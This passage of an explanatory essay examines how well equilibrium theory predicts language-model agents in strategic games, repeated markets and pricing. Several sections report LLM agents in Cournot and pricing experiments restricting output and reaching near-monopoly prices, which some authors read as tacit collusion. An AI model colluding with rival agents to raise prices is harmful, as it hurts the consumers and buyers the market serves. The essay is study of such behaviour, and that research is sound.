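The row player's prize for (Top, Left) is k, which Foster set to 2, 4 or 8. The row player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs, which don't change with k, so the row player should choose Top half the time whatever k is. The column player should choose Left with probability 1/k.

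The models didn't do this. When k was 8, each of the six chose Top in at least 95% of its answers if it reasoned and had no tool for generating random numbers. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, people chose Top 96% of the time. An opponent who knows this can choose Right and get close to 2 a game, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

With k at 2, the models nearly always chose whichever action came first. Their overall frequencies were close to 50%, as equilibrium requires, only because Foster varied the order of the options. A similar problem affects the distance measure in the 48-game study. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos switched off random sampling, three of their models played ordinary matching pennies by alternating between the two actions in step. The frequencies were exactly even, so the distance was 0, but the same player won every round.

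Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities but still argued for one action. The models also struggled when Foster told them which probabilities to use. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models nearly always chose the more likely action.

Access to a random number generator largely fixed this second problem. In the game itself, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played close to equilibrium because they used the generator in most of their decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in only 38% of decisions when k was 8. An informed opponent could still gain 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff against the other four models.

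The share of games with a pure equilibrium therefore doesn't limit how often an observer can predict an AI agent's choice. With k at 8, a forecast of Top is right at least 95% of the time in a game with no pure equilibrium. But the forecast relies on the models' known habits, and an opponent who learns those habits will change its own play. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of repeated rock-paper-scissors, Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponent in a more sophisticated way than people did. A habit that such an opponent can detect may not remain useful for prediction for long.

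### When nobody states the payoffs

In all of these experiments, the players are told every available action and the payoffs for every outcome. This lets researchers test whether a model can identify an equilibrium and whether it then acts on it. They can also change one thing at a time, such as a label or the opponent, while keeping the payoffs the same.

Agents seldom have such a payoff table in real interactions, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, outcomes, intentions and strategies can all be ambiguous. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate a delivery date. Neither knows what a week's delay would cost the other company, and either may propose something the other hadn't considered, such as a partial delivery. Each agent has to infer the game for itself, and the two inferred games may have different equilibria. A model that finds the equilibrium in 99% of the tables it is given can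 still choose the wrong action if it misjudges what the other side wants.

The observer has the same problem. In the experiments, the researchers could calculate the equilibrium because they had written the payoffs. An observer forecasting the delivery negotiation in the same way would first have to estimate both companies' costs, and an error could change which outcome is the equilibrium or how many equilibria there are.

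## Repeated games and markets run by algorithms

Agents that set prices, bid for advertising space or order supplies usually deal with the same counterparts many times. Each can respond to what the others did earlier, so a strategy specifies an action for every possible history of play. The single round that they repeat, called the stage game, may have exactly one pure equilibrium while the repeated game has a great many.

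### How repetition adds equilibria

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and can also represent the probability of another round.

Both players adopt the same plan: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and defect forever once anyone has. A player who sticks to the plan gets 3 in every round, which is worth

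3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ⋯ = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + ⋯ = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

If we multiply both totals by 1 − δ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, δ = 1/2 gives two rounds on average, so the players don't need a long relationship to sustain cooperation.

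Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium for any δ, because a player who cooperates against a constant defector only loses. The players can also take turns defecting, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next. The threat of permanent defection sustains this once δ reaches 1/4, because the player due to get 0 compares 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on with 1 forever. Another equilibrium is unequal: one player always cooperates and the other defects in every third round, for average payoffs of 2 and 3.67. The same threat sustains it once δ is about 0.75.

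The general result is the folk theorem. Any average payoffs that the players could produce by moving among the outcomes of the stage game are possible in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold them to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can hold the other below 1, so the theorem covers every achievable pair of average payoffs that are both above 1.

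Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a version of the folk theorem that uses the plan above. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the stage game, players who are likely enough to meet again can reach that outcome in equilibrium. Among random two-by-two games with one pure equilibrium, this applies directly to the 6.5% in which another outcome is better for both players. The full folk theorem adds more equilibria, both good and bad. With the earlier fine of 3 for defecting, the only pure equilibrium of a single round gives both players 3. But each player can hold the other to 0 by defecting, so patient players can also be in an equilibrium that gives them much less than 3.

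Repeated games are easier to predict in two cases. In a zero-sum game, each player can guarantee the value of the game in every round, so every equilibrium of the repeated game gives the same average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it whatever happened earlier. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning leads back to defection in the first round.

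### Agents that learn to predict each other

Learning might narrow the possibilities. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which AI agents in an infinitely repeated game end up close to an equilibrium without special training.

A "reasonably reasoning" agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponents might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule as it watches them play. After an initial period, which may be long, its own plan is within any chosen margin ε of the best one, given those beliefs. Kang requires only a nearly best plan because language models sample their answers and so don't reliably pick the best action. The agent's initial beliefs must also not rule out anything that can happen.

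Kang suggests that a model can meet the second requirement by sampling one hypothesis about the opponent and best-responding to it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best plan is at most the probability that two such samples differ. For example, an agent that assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another has an expected loss of at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss approaches zero as the agent becomes certain. However, the method requires the opponent's actual strategy to be on the agent's finite list of hypotheses. This is hard to satisfy when the opponent is also learning, because the list must then include its whole learning rule.

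The theorem also excludes some stage games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Every two-player game without ties that has a pure equilibrium qualifies, regardless of how many it has, because a player who commits to an equilibrium action gets at least as much as the opponent could hold them to.

Kang proves that, under these conditions, play will with probability one eventually stay within any chosen distance of an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes or identify the equilibrium, and by the folk theorem, the possible equilibria can have very different outcomes. Kang also proves that agents that predict only the opponent's next action and best-respond to it approach an equilibrium of the stage game. If the stage game has a unique equilibrium, it would be a good forecast for those agents.

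The experiments show how much depends on this difference. Kang had Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, play five games against a copy of itself:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- Battle of the Sexes
- a game between two firms that can charge a regular price, run a promotion or start a price war
- a game between a helper and a recipient who can work or shirk
- a game between a seller who chooses the quality of a product and a buyer who decides whether to buy

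Each setting had 20 runs. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after that. The model answered directly, predicted the opponent's next action before answering, or used the sampling method to choose a longer plan.

Kang first counted how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either an equilibrium of the stage game or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Both reasoning methods scored 100% in all five games, and direct answers scored 100% in four. The test is lenient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so two players tossing coins would score 50%.

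In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative arrangement for each game and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. Play matched that arrangement at least 99.5% of the time with the sampling method and never with the other two. When Kang withheld the payoff tables and gave each player only noisy private payoffs, the sampling method still scored between 73% and 79%, and the others at most 15%. All three methods used the same model, game and prompt information, so to predict play, an observer would also have needed to know how the model reasoned. By naming an equilibrium, the prompt had also removed much of the difficulty of choosing one.

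### Language models in repeated markets

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a version in which a firm that produces x earns x × (15 − total output). The best response to a rival's output of y is (15 − y)/2, so in the only equilibrium of a single round both firms produce 5 and earn 25. If each produces 3.75 instead, each earns 28.1, but either firm could then earn 31.6 by raising its output to 5.625 if the other stayed at 3.75.

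Best responses in this game lead quickly back to 5. From 3.75, they go to 5.6, 4.7, 5.2 and so on. The game is a nearly ideal case for the argument about AI agents, because it has a single pure equilibrium that simple adjustment always reaches.

Yao and colleagues had copies of Gemini Pro play a repeated game. Both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. When the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, the agent raised its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent made a large cut. The agents knew when the game would end, and cooperation broke down near that point. One agent produced 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent played its exact best response. Reasoning backward from the known last round would have predicted an output of 5 throughout, which was wrong for most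 of the game.

Yao and colleagues found that the agents' instructions made a large difference. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. When the prompt didn't mention a time horizon, agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play.

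In the second game, agents bid for shares of a resource. An agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of the bids. With two agents, each values the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 each, but they would earn 0.9 each if both bid 0.1. Agents reached similarly low bids in three runs of ten rounds. However, the prompt included a statement that everyone gains when bids fall together, and advice to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. The result shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would think of one.

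Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. When groups of more than two agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, they behaved erratically and didn't approach the best joint outcome, even though the total was enough for each agent to work out its own payoff. Two firms that valued production very differently mostly played best responses.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had each agent choose its output and an investment that lowered its costs. The agents did not have the market's formulas and had to learn how it worked from earlier results. Against a firm that always played the equilibrium, GPT-4 found the best output and investment in all three runs, after 30 rounds on average. It also reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that played its best response to the previous round.

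Two GPT-4 agents did not reach the equilibrium when they played against each other. In nine runs of 300 rounds, average prices over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price. The agents restricted output, sometimes to half the equilibrium level, and usually earned more than in equilibrium, though their profits were not always equal. Two best-responding firms starting from any state the agents passed through would have come within 1% of the equilibrium output in about three steps.

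Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents were deliberately colluding without communicating. They argue that the agents were able to optimise, because investment, unlike output, stayed close to its best level. This is some evidence of collusion, but investment was the easier choice, since investing the maximum was best almost whatever the rival did. The three-step calculation shows that best-responding firms would have found the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 knew how to find it. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Still, a forecast based on the stage game clearly failed to predict the observed prices, whether or not the agents intended to collude.

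With more firms, prices came closer to equilibrium but did not reach it. In a market with five GPT-4 firms, average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium price. The four larger firms cut output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than in equilibrium and at times doubled its profit. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms with best-responders, prices came very close to equilibrium. Knowing how those two firms made decisions would therefore have helped a forecaster more than knowing that the equilibrium was unique.

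### Pricing algorithms and who chooses them

Concern about pricing software predates language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each price and updates the estimate with experience. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price and to temporarily punish price cuts.

Later researchers have disputed how well this result applies to real markets. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, note that the sellers needed about 1.5 million rounds to reach it. That would take about 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes, the interval the paper gives for Amazon. The two sellers also used identical settings, which real competitors would have no reason to do unless they had coordinated beforehand.

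Luo and colleagues therefore treated the choice of software itself as a game. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in advance and grouped them by how well they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation. A seller chose a group and a speed of further learning, then faced a rival for 10,000 rounds, or about three months. The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit).

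When sellers had equal costs of 1, the choice of software had a pure equilibrium with about 70% collusion and a mixed one with about 50%. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80%. When one seller had lower costs, it did better by competing, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues found 76% collusion with an even larger cost gap, but their sellers used matching algorithms. Collusion also fell when the sellers had less time or started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn.

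The same paper tested language models over 50 rounds with four possible prices. GPT-5-nano went to the competitive price almost immediately. GPT-5-mini did too if it had no earlier history, unless the starting prices were high. But when the researchers supplied a history of play against a cooperative opponent, two setups of the model were pure equilibria, and both led to nearly full collusion, even against each other. An observer could then forecast high prices without knowing which equilibrium the sellers had chosen. Luo and colleagues couldn't replicate an influential 2024 finding by Fish and colleagues that language models collude without such preparation. The original models were no longer available, and the newer ones mostly didn't collude without it.

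In theory, a unique prediction can even be restored when sellers choose algorithms instead of prices. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two sellers who each choose a rule that sets their own price according to the competitor's. The rules respond quickly, but the sellers can revise them only occasionally. With two possible prices and standard profit functions, the only equilibrium outcome is the monopoly price, rather than the competitive one. With more prices there can be several equilibria, but in all of them both sellers earn more than under competition.

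### Mechanisms that sustain cooperation

CoopEval compares several ways to change a game so that selfish players can cooperate in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play.

Without any mechanism, the models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This is good evidence for the second premise of the argument about AI agents, at least for single rounds with stated payoffs and selfish instructions. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

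- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see the partners' past actions, in one version together with the records of earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them. It might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

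In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator gives 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector gives 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does, so the game again has a single pure equilibrium, mutual cooperation, which gives each player more than mutual defection would.

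The table gives the average scores across the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
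| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria under every mechanism in the table, since players can sustain defection by ignoring mediators and rejecting contracts. Counting equilibria therefore can't explain why the scores range from 0.23 to 0.80. The theory fits the effect of δ in repeated play better. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent punishment can sustain cooperation once δ reaches (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, and changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9, both above that threshold, made no clear difference to the models' behaviour. Under reputation, however, a lower chance of future rounds went with more cooperation, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory.

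The last column comes closest to a reliable forecast, since selection led to nearly full cooperation under every mechanism it covers. But the forecast depends on users continuing to switch to whichever of these six models scores best, and on the models' behaviour staying the same as users switch.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Researchers studying a deployed system have to work without a payoff table. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations there have had to report price changes to a public authority in real time, which gives researchers detailed data and lets each station's software monitor its rivals' prices closely.

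No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behaviour. Two of them describe the method in an article of the same name, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

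Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that head offices made adoption cheaper regardless of local conditions. They estimate that the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. Margins did not rise if only some adopted.

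The 2020 and 2021 versions of the study both found that margins rise when two competing stations adopt pricing software, but their estimates of the rise differ. Assad and colleagues put it at 28% in 2020, and a working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) put it at 38%. The 2021 version used a different set of measures, with an average effect of 9% and about 30% of stations counted as adopters. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), classed the 2020 version as "weak positive" evidence.

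Stations without local competitors saw no rise in margins, which helps to rule out better prediction of demand or wholesale prices as the explanation, since that should have helped those stations too. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow an increase. Both findings fit algorithms that gradually learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

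They don't establish which game the stations are playing. The working paper cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which competing algorithms raise prices without collusion, and work by Hansen and colleagues in which algorithms overprice because they make correlated mistakes. The researchers also couldn't observe whether competing stations use the same software. If they do, one company may in effect be setting both prices. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs made a similar allegation in more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents.

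Even perfect data on prices and profits might not show which game the agents are playing. Two agents that cooperate in every round produce the same record of actions whether they are playing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma under the threat of permanent punishment or one with a fine of 3 for defecting. Yet the pure equilibrium of the stage game is mutual defection in the first case and mutual cooperation in the second. An observer could tell the two apart only by seeing what happens after a defection, and neither agent defects if the threat works.
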